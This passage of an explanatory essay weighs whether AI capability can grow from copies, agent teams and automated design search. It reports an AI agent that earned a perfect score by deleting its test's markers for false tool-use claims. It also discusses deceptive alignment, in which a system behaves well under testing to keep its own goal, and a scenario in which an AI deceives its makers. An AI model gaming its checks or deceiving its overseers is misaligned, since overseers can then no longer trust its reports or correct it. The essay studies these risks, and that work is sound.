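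The proof also doesn't cover models that read their own output, as language models now routinely do. When a model writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, each new token is added to the input, so the next pass through the blocks can build on it. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem a circuit of T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on tasks such as combining shuffles and repeatedly squaring a number. A few layers were enough when the transformers wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed great depth or failed altogether.

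*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that for an input of n tokens, writing out about log n steps adds very little to what a transformer can compute. With about n steps, a transformer can keep track of the cups for any number of shuffles. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

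Running a network's blocks several times before it answers also adds depth, as in the small looping networks of 2025. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of passes.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) extended these results to AI in general in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They think that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change, progress requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate this with Sudoku. A player can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra players hardly help, even if the total work is the same as for several easy puzzles.

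Liu and colleagues also give the example of Rule 110, a cellular automaton. Finding the value of one cell a thousand rows down seems, in general, to require working through the rows in order. This follows from the standard belief that some problems cannot be solved efficiently in parallel, whereas the claim that mathematical questions also require serial work is only a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem can be serial in the worst case even if most cases people meet have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

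If they are right, adding units side by side will not be enough for premise 3. Written reasoning removes the barrier but takes time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 17 minutes for a chain of 100,000 tokens, and a second data centre will not halve that time. Training has a similar problem. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) points out that researchers have largely avoided networks that must be trained step by step, because current hardware runs them badly, and suggests that some abilities may require such networks.

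### Many tries at one problem

The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With a 2 per cent chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The extra tries are useful only if someone can tell which answer is correct.

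The same calculation gives too high a figure for a set of problems. Suppose a system has a 4 per cent chance per try on each problem in half the set and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 2 per cent, but after 100 tries it will have solved only about 49 per cent of the set, and further tries will barely help.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try to repair a set of real software faults, and checked the repairs with each project's own tests. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one try each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system then available fixed 43 per cent with one try. If the model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given fault on each try, 250 tries would almost certainly have fixed them all, so it must have had very little chance on many of the faults it left unfixed.

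Running several copies of a cheap model could also cost less than running one expensive model. Five tries per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one try with GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39.

Results without an automatic checker were much worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 82.9 per cent of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 100 tries, and 98.4 per cent in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at most from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent over the same range. The extra tries produced many correct answers that these methods failed to select.

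### When voting helps

Voting works well if the voters make independent mistakes and each is right more often than not. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority of a panel of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

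Copies of one model do not make independent mistakes, because they have the same weights. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between any two voters. The last factor shows how much the correlation reduces the value of a large panel. N correlated voters are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

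A majority vote can still reach the right answer when the voters' errors are correlated, as long as the shared influence doesn't make most of them wrong. Suppose each copy has a 70 per cent chance of being right on four questions in five, but only a 30 per cent chance on the fifth, which is misleading. One copy is right 62 per cent of the time. A very large panel gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80 per cent.

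Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between answers from different models. At that correlation, thirty answers provide less information than two independent ones. The models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, but mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the correlation.

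In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

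Using better models may not make their mistakes less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar mistakes, as did models from the same developer. This is a good reason not to treat agreement between copies as strong evidence that they are right.

### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task and exchange messages. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans an investigation, gives parts of it to other agents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. A team of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list of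 companies, whereas the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

However, the test did not give both sides the same resources. Teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. It also found that most programming tasks suited teams less well than research did, because fewer parts could be done independently.

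In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. They gave each team the same total number of tokens for thinking as the single agent. With a budget of 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 per cent of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, answered 38.0 per cent correctly. The single agent scored highest or statistically tied for highest at every budget they tried except 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason.

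They also give a theoretical reason: an agent writes its message to a colleague from the information it has, so the message cannot carry more information about the answer than the agent already had. An ideal single agent that had read everything would therefore do at least as well as the colleague. But real models overlook details in long texts, and a team that sorts the material first may make up for this. The argument is also only about information, so it doesn't show that one agent would finish as soon as a team.

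*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested alone and in four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same total number of reasoning rounds. The table shows how much the success rates of the best and worst kinds of team differed from a single agent's.

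| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied by task. Analysing a company is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while another reads the company's official filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe and putting the blocks in place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

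Teams also tended to do worse than one agent when that agent alone already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. They also report that agents working separately amplify errors 17-fold, but this figure measures extra work in the records of each run. Measured by failed tasks, errors increased only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

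No team in these experiments had more than four agents, and on two of the six tests each combination faced only 20 problems. Studies of larger teams also report diminishing returns. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, four agents have 12 one-way channels and 20 agents have 380. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams of identical agents used tokens in proportion to the square of the team's size, and that performance generally rose to a peak and then fell as teams grew. On logic problems, one older model was 27 per cent less accurate with eight agents than with one.

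*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that lost nothing by helping each other. Doubling a team of o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised its total output by 82 per cent but cut its efficiency from 95 to 47 per cent. Larger models do not reliably cooperate better. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) had teams collect resources, meet at a site and build something together at the same moment. Nearly all the models earned at most 2 per cent of the available reward for construction, and the best earned 7 per cent.

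Some of these failures look like poor management. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an analysis of seven systems for running agent teams. The analysis traced failures to unclear roles, information that never reached the agent that needed it, and wrong decisions about when a task was finished. Better software or training could reduce all of these problems, but the steps of a serial task would still have to happen in order.

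### What emergence means

People who expect a large group of simple parts to become intelligent often say that intelligence will emerge. A behaviour is emergent if the whole system shows it but the rules for the individual parts don't describe it. The travelling patterns in Rule 110 are emergent because the rule only sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours.

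Under this definition, emergent behaviour can be well understood. Anyone who runs Rule 110 from the same starting row will get the same patterns, and Cook understood them well enough to build a computer from them. Emergent behaviour can also appear gradually, although machine-learning researchers often use "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow.

Emergent behaviour is also common, and much of it is useless. Drivers who each keep a safe distance can produce a traffic jam that no driver intended. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 agents for a simple question, and some agents distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic reports that small changes to the lead agent can alter the other agents' behaviour unpredictably. These are all examples of emergence, but none of them makes the group more intelligent. Premise 3 requires the stronger claim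 that adding parts produces useful abilities, which doesn't follow from the definition of emergence.

### New abilities or more of the same work

A network given more units before training can learn things that a smaller one could not. Copies made after training all start with the same learned content, so repeated sampling can only bring out what one copy already has some chance of doing. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one try per problem and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 tries per problem.

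The distinction is less sharp in practice. An ability that succeeds once in 5,000 tries is useless to someone with one copy but quite valuable to someone with 10,000 copies and a reliable test for success. Even 10,000 copies don't help if the ability succeeds only once in 10³⁰ tries.

A team of identical copies can do more than repeat one attempt, because its members can work on different parts of a problem and build on one another's results. But a single copy with enough time and storage could do the same work by taking each member's role in turn and keeping separate notes for each, just as a serial computer can simulate a parallel network. In that sense, identical copies add speed rather than ability. Speed may still determine what gets done, because a thousand copies can finish in a day divisible work that would take one copy nearly three years, which is too late for some purposes.

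Anthropic compares its teams to human societies, which became far more capable through cooperation while individual people changed much less. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people in a society spend years learning different things. A surgeon and an engineer have different skills, whereas copies of one model start with the same knowledge and often make the same mistakes.

Copies can acquire different knowledge if developers train them separately or let them keep what they learn while working. Developers can also use the work of many copies to teach all of them something new. When a program can check the answers to a set of problems, developers collect many attempts at each problem and adjust the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. Every later copy may then routinely solve a problem that one copy in a thousand had solved by luck. This method requires a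 reliable check, so it works better for mathematics and programming than for tasks whose results are hard to judge.

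## How designs are searched for

More units and more copies help only if someone has a design worth repeating. Premise 4 is that design search can find one. Automated searches have produced useful circuits, programs and networks for decades, and evolution produced the human brain. But a search that people have the resources to run might be unable to find a generally intelligent design that nobody has thought of.

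### The search loop

Every design search repeats the same few steps. In 1996, the engineer Adrian Thompson used them to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where it got its input.

1. Propose: the program started with 50 random strings.
2. Build: it loaded each string onto the chip, which turned the string into a physical circuit.
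3. Score: it played both tones and measured how much the circuit's average output differed between them.
4. Keep: it saved the best string and picked parents for the next generation, favouring those with high scores.
5. Vary: it combined pairs of parents, flipped a few bits at random and went back to step 2.

There are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings, but the search succeeded within 5,000 generations, or 250,000 trials, because a slightly better circuit got a slightly higher score. The final circuit gave a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other.

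Thompson could not at first explain how it worked. The chip had no clock, and its cells switched in billionths of a second, yet the circuit could tell a cycle lasting a thousandth of a second from one lasting a ten-thousandth. Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary. A few others had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. It also worked less well on another part of the same chip. The score measured only the output from one piece of silicon, so selection could favour physical quirks that an engineer would not rely on. A later analysis explained part of the circuit's behaviour.

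### What evolution shows

Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if a blind process could do this, engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone wondering how hard it is to evolve would have to live on one of those planets. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve.

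This is called an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin toss. Heads puts ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails puts a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One person learns she is in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group of observers she belongs to. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent are, so she should think heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number. The two factors cancel, so she should think heads and tails are equally likely.

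Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption and starts out undecided between easy and very hard evolution should consider easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it produces that many more observers. No realistic biological evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little evidence. Without the assumption, the details of Earth's history matter as evidence.

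Some kinds of intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from humans. The selection effect guarantees that every necessary step happened once among human ancestors, but not that similar steps happened elsewhere. These cases therefore suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal did not take extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the first nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, and about the final step to human ability, which happened only once. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be scaled up to human level.

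The timing of human evolution also provides evidence about how many unlikely steps it required. The physicist Brandon Carter defined a hard step as one that would, on average, take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs n successive hard steps, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ, so on the few planets where intelligence evolves, it usually arrives near the end of the habitable period. Humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through Earth's. With seven hard steps, intelligence would arrive at least this early on 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the planets where it evolves. With fifty, it would do so on only about one in 70,000. This makes a long series of hard steps unlikely, and the same model suggests that at most one occurred after the split from chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, so a single step could still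 have been almost impossibly unlikely.

Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that nothing obvious connects the time intelligence typically takes to evolve with the lifetime of a star, so the typical time is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared earlier, so it is probably much longer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that without the Self-Indication Assumption the evidence is mixed, and perhaps moderately supports the view that evolving intelligence was not extremely hard.

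### The cost of repeating evolution

A search can be reliable and still cost too much. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating the evolution of nervous systems. If each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Other animals bring this to perhaps 10²⁵. To fit a billion years into one year, a simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life. With a very simple model of a neuron, which needs 1,000 FLOP for each second of its activity, the computer would have to perform

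10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second

Their full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the model is. The low end looks about a thousand times too low, because their crudest model gives 10³⁴. The fastest computer in 2012 reached 10¹⁶. Even at 10³¹, a year of simulation would take about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, hundreds of billions of times as much as the largest AI training runs of 2025, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

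An engineer could avoid much of this work. Evolution had to select for traits such as resistance to parasites, and it often favoured animals that matured quickly over clever ones. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a better-directed search might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good basis for choosing between these figures. They doubted that the savings would be enough. But their estimate is for a search that starts with the first nervous systems, while today's searches start with networks that already learn.

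### Clune and Byrnes on who will design the learner

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, a search that would produce general AI with as little human design as possible. Most researchers, he observed, invent separate building blocks such as attention or memory and assume that someone will eventually combine them. He listed dozens of these blocks and thought that combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme. His alternative has three parts, which he calls pillars:

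- a search for architectures, which in his usage means how a network's parts are arranged;
- a search for learning algorithms, the rules by which networks change with experience;
- the automatic creation of environments to learn in.

Clune thought the third pillar was the hardest and the least studied. He had recently helped build POET, a program that invents new obstacle courses for simulated walkers as they improve. Without a source of new tasks, a search stops making progress once its candidates have mastered the tasks people gave it.

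Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision first wrote programs by hand, then combined hand-made edge detectors with learning, and finally let networks learn everything. Clune expected the design of learning systems to also move from hand design to learning. He thought an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce general AI before the manual approach did, though he was very unsure. He also expected the result to be a complex machine whose workings nobody understood, which is part of premise 5.

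Byrnes took nearly the opposite view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He expected people to write the learning algorithm and use automated search only to tune settings such as the number of layers. In his view, automated design works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. An image recogniser fits this description, because a computer can test it thousands of times a second and nobody could write down everything that makes a truck look like a truck. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run but rest on a few general principles that people can understand.

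Byrnes thought a search would get enough feedback to tune a human design but not to invent a new one, because each trial takes so long. Running many trials at once would help, if someone could pay for them.

Byrnes also argued that a design found by blind search would run slowly. For example, if an intelligent system needs to store and look up facts, a search over large neural networks might find a way to do this by multiplying tables of numbers. A programmer who understood the need would use the computer's own memory, which could be many times faster. He compared AI research to the work of the Wright brothers, who studied birds but did not use an evolutionary search to design their aeroplane.

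The two views imply different risks. If Byrnes is right, people will probably understand the learning algorithm when they find it, although they may not understand what it has learned. If Clune is right, they may not understand the algorithm either.

### From fixed menus to basic operations

Early results mostly fit Byrnes's view. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others. The first network chose features such as the size of each layer's filters, and was rewarded based on how accurately the resulting network classified images. The search trained 12,800 networks on up to 800 chips at once, and the best one performed about as well as the best human designs.

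But people had written the list of options. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar found that choosing at random from such a list could do about as well as leading search methods, so much of the success came from the people who chose the options.

Real and colleagues tried to do without the list in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Their candidates were short programs made of basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the results. Starting from empty programs, an evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. It then added known refinements, such as averaging the weights over the course of training.

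This is good evidence that a search can find a short learning algorithm with very little help. But the tasks were simple, such as telling two kinds of small image apart, and even on easy tasks a good program could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidates. The search also rediscovered known methods instead of finding a new kind of learner.

### Language models as designers

Since 2025, most prominent searches have used language models to propose changes. This avoids much of the waste of random variation, because a model trained on the research literature can suggest changes that are likely to work. It also weakens Byrnes's argument about running speed, since the models write ordinary code that can use a computer's memory directly.

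Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in 2025. Its language models read earlier programs and their scores and suggest edits, and automatic tests determine which versions are kept. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened their training by 1 per cent. These results are improvements to algorithms and code rather than a new architecture.

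Zhang, Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. Over 80 rounds, its success rate at fixing real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, but the language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the search improved the harness around the model, not the network's architecture. In another experiment, the researchers scored the agent on how rarely it falsely claimed to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect these false claims.

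A simpler kind of search keeps only the best design found so far. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a prototype by Karpathy in which a language model edits a training program, runs it for five minutes, checks the score, and keeps or undoes the change. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, tested a similar rule for ten weeks. One agent made about a hundred changes, one at a time, to an unusual type of transformer for images, using about 2,400 hours of chip time. One early change produced roughly 80 per cent of the total improvement on one set of images, and progress later stalled for dozens of experiments. Progress resumed after the researchers let the agent read published papers and change more of the code. They changed several things about the setup at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

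The agent preferred small, safe changes, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute mainly to a rule that undid any change that lowered the score. Suppose changes A and B each lower the score by one point alone but raise it by three points together. A search with this rule will reject each one and never find the combination. The final network was usable on a large standard set of images but worse than the best existing networks, so the search had improved a known kind of design.

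### ASI-Arch and its critics

The largest published claim about architecture search comes from *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper applied a system called ASI-Arch to linear attention, a family of designs that, like Mamba, keep only a fixed-size summary of the text. Language models proposed and coded each design, trained it, and wrote an analysis that later proposals could use. Each design's score gave equal weight to its improvement in prediction error, its improvement on standard tests, and another language model's rating of it.

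ASI-Arch tried 1,773 small networks of 20 million weights. Of these, 1,350 beat a human design called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, another human design. The claim that ASI-Arch achieved nearly three times Mamba2's improvement is based on their gains over DeltaNet, which were 0.97 and 0.34 percentage points.

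Differences this small could be partly noise. On one of the 14 tests, a set of yes-or-no questions, the networks' scores ranged from 54 to 63 per cent, enough to change the average by about 0.65 points. One of the five chosen designs beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. Two shorter repeats of the search followed similar paths, but that doesn't show that the final differences between networks would remain if they were retrained.

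The paper's first version was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat a world champion at Go, and claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a forum post that its host site flagged as low quality, nevertheless makes some fair criticisms. A language model's rating made up a third of the score, so a well-written justification might raise the score. The supposed law was a straight line on one graph. The winning designs combined existing parts in elaborate ways and contained no surprising new idea.

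Xu and colleagues' data partly support the last criticism. They had a language model trace where each part of each design came from, and it attributed 51.7 per cent of the ideas to human papers. The strongest networks generally had several parallel routes for information, with gates controlling how much each contributed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) raises a broader doubt about this family of networks. When all the networks it compared had the same small component for mixing neighbouring tokens, Mamba2 and an improved DeltaNet did only marginally better than a simpler linear design. It didn't test ASI-Arch's networks, but its results suggest that a hundred winning designs in this field could contain very few new ideas.

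### Newer searches and a discovered learning rule

Several systems from 2026 were designed to give the search more freedom. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a language model to write the starting design and the range of options, then searches those options in the conventional way. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) starts with no design. Even without a list of options, earlier work still influences the search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) warns that language models' proposals are often biased towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data.

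Searching from basic operations has a similar problem. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026), every successful design used some form of attention. But the search had few alternatives, because it could combine information from different tokens only through attention or convolution (mixing neighbouring tokens), so the result might not mean that attention is especially good.

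Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tried to get more varied ideas from a team of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra by giving each copy a profile of a different scientific field and letting it keep its own notes. In 80 rounds, the team tested 63 networks and found a way to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent linear-attention design. The new network adds a second memory, which makes the same contribution whatever the network is looking up. This memory learns from each error first, and the original memory then corrects what remains. The new network scored 1.04 on the researchers' combined measure of improvement. A team without the profiles reached 0.54, and one whose copies lost their notes between rounds reached 0.56. These gaps are large, but the comparison appears to rest on one run of each version.

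The improvement was also smaller outside the search. During the search, the new network scored 50 per cent on finding facts hidden in long texts, compared with 29 per cent for the original. In a fuller test the scores were 29.8 and 25.8, and when Liu and colleagues enlarged both networks to 1.3 billion weights, the scores were 67.3 and 66.9. The search used an easier version of the test, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show how a search can exaggerate the benefit of the design it selects. At the larger size, the new network still did better than the original on every type of test, so the search did find an improvement, though to a known architecture.

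Sometimes changing the architecture doesn't help. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) found that an agent that could only tune the training settings did better on text describing small molecules than one that could also redesign the network. The experiment used networks of about 8.6 million weights and only three to five runs of each version.

Using a different method, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to finding a new kind of design in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). They searched for the rule by which an agent learns from rewards, which people normally write. A second network received an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produced targets for the agent to move towards. As many agents learned to play video games this way, the program adjusted the second network so that agents following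 its targets would get more reward. The resulting rule beat the leading human-written ones on 57 Atari games and also worked well on types of game that weren't used to discover it.

People designed the agents and the search framework, but they did not write the rule. By the definition used here, a learning rule is part of the architecture, so this is a new design in an important respect. It is a counterexample to Byrnes's 2021 observation that no leading learning algorithm had come from an automated search. His argument about slow trials applies less here, because the method calculates which small changes to the rule would help instead of guessing. The rule is hard to understand because it is a trained network. The researchers showed that some of its predictions anticipated important events such as large rewards, but they could not reduce it to a short formula.

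Automated search therefore supports premise 4 in a limited form. It can improve an existing design and discover a learning rule within a framework that people have chosen. None of these systems has found anything comparable to the transformer. This may be partly because they test candidates at small scale, and so could reject a design whose advantage, like the transformer's, grows with compute.

### Automated research inside the laboratories

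Published systems may lag behind those AI companies use internally. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from below 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

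These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only about 1.35 (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its results. The 26 per cent covers all kinds of research and development, so it doesn't measure how often Claude proposes a new architecture or whether its proposals work, but it shows that a company can automate much of the search loop without any single discovery attracting attention.

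### Mesa-optimisation

A search that selects designs by their scores may select a system with the wrong goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens when a search produces a system that itself searches, comparing possible actions and choosing those that best serve some goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective. The outer search is the base optimiser, and the standard it scores designs by is the base objective. Evolution, the usual example, selected human ancestors for how well they reproduced, but people use contraception because they want other things.

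Suppose a search tests agents in a video game in which a coin always lies next to the right-hand wall. One agent heads for the coin and another heads for the wall. Both get perfect scores, so their scores give no reason to prefer the first. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents could still get past the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. This shows that a system can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. It doesn't show that the agents were mesa-optimisers, because they may have followed simple habits without comparing possible actions.

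Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about what they called deceptive alignment, in which a system understands that it is being tested and behaves well during the search in order to survive it with its own goal intact. Such a system would get the same score as one with the intended goal, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. In 2019 this was only a theoretical possibility.

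They also argued that a preference for short designs could make mesa-optimisers more likely, because a general method of planning and a goal may take far fewer bits to specify than a separate rule for every situation. People could not tell from such a design's score which goal it pursued. The problem would remain even if people wrote the learning algorithm, because the goal could still arise during training. Byrnes expected very difficult versions of this problem whether people or an automated search designed the learner.

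## Why a simple design could raise catastrophic risk

Premise 5 is a forecast that if a search finds a short design that produces general intelligence, someone will scale it up before anyone understands or controls it. Premise 6 is the conclusion that the risk from advanced AI is therefore higher. The forecast could be wrong, because people might first study the design for years and learn to use it safely. The conclusion also depends on how suddenly the ability appears, who has it first, how much compute it needs, how easily it spreads and what goals the trained system has.

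### Byrnes's scenario

In 2025, Byrnes described a future in which all of these go badly. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He instead expects researchers playing with small, obscure models to find a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, and guesses that this will take 5 to 25 years.

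In Byrnes's scenario, the new kind of learner looks unimpressive until it starts to do intellectual work that language models can't, because they already do most useful things better. He thinks that getting from there to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, where he estimates that the same progress takes millions of person-years. His scenario doesn't require the AI to improve its own design, though that could shorten the process further.

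Byrnes compares the result to a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking very fast and sharing their thoughts. They would not know everything, but after a day of reading about an unfamiliar subject, they could understand it better than any human expert. The AI could reach this level while its developers were still testing it, in a world otherwise much like today's. Byrnes expects that by then enough chips will exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, so the AI could soon manage without people. He argues separately that, without a conceptual breakthrough in safety, such an AI would deceive its makers and not care whether anyone lived or died.

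His most striking claim is that one consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for video games, might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. This is a guess, based on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and he didn't defend it in the scenario. He puts the compute for training at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Byrnes's figure would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten data-centre chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need

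2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten such chips and to finish in perhaps a couple of weeks, so his numbers are roughly consistent, though they could still be wrong. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. A machine may not need a number for every synapse, since much of the brain's wiring may be accidental, but nobody knows how many numbers it would need.

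### Whether worse versions come first

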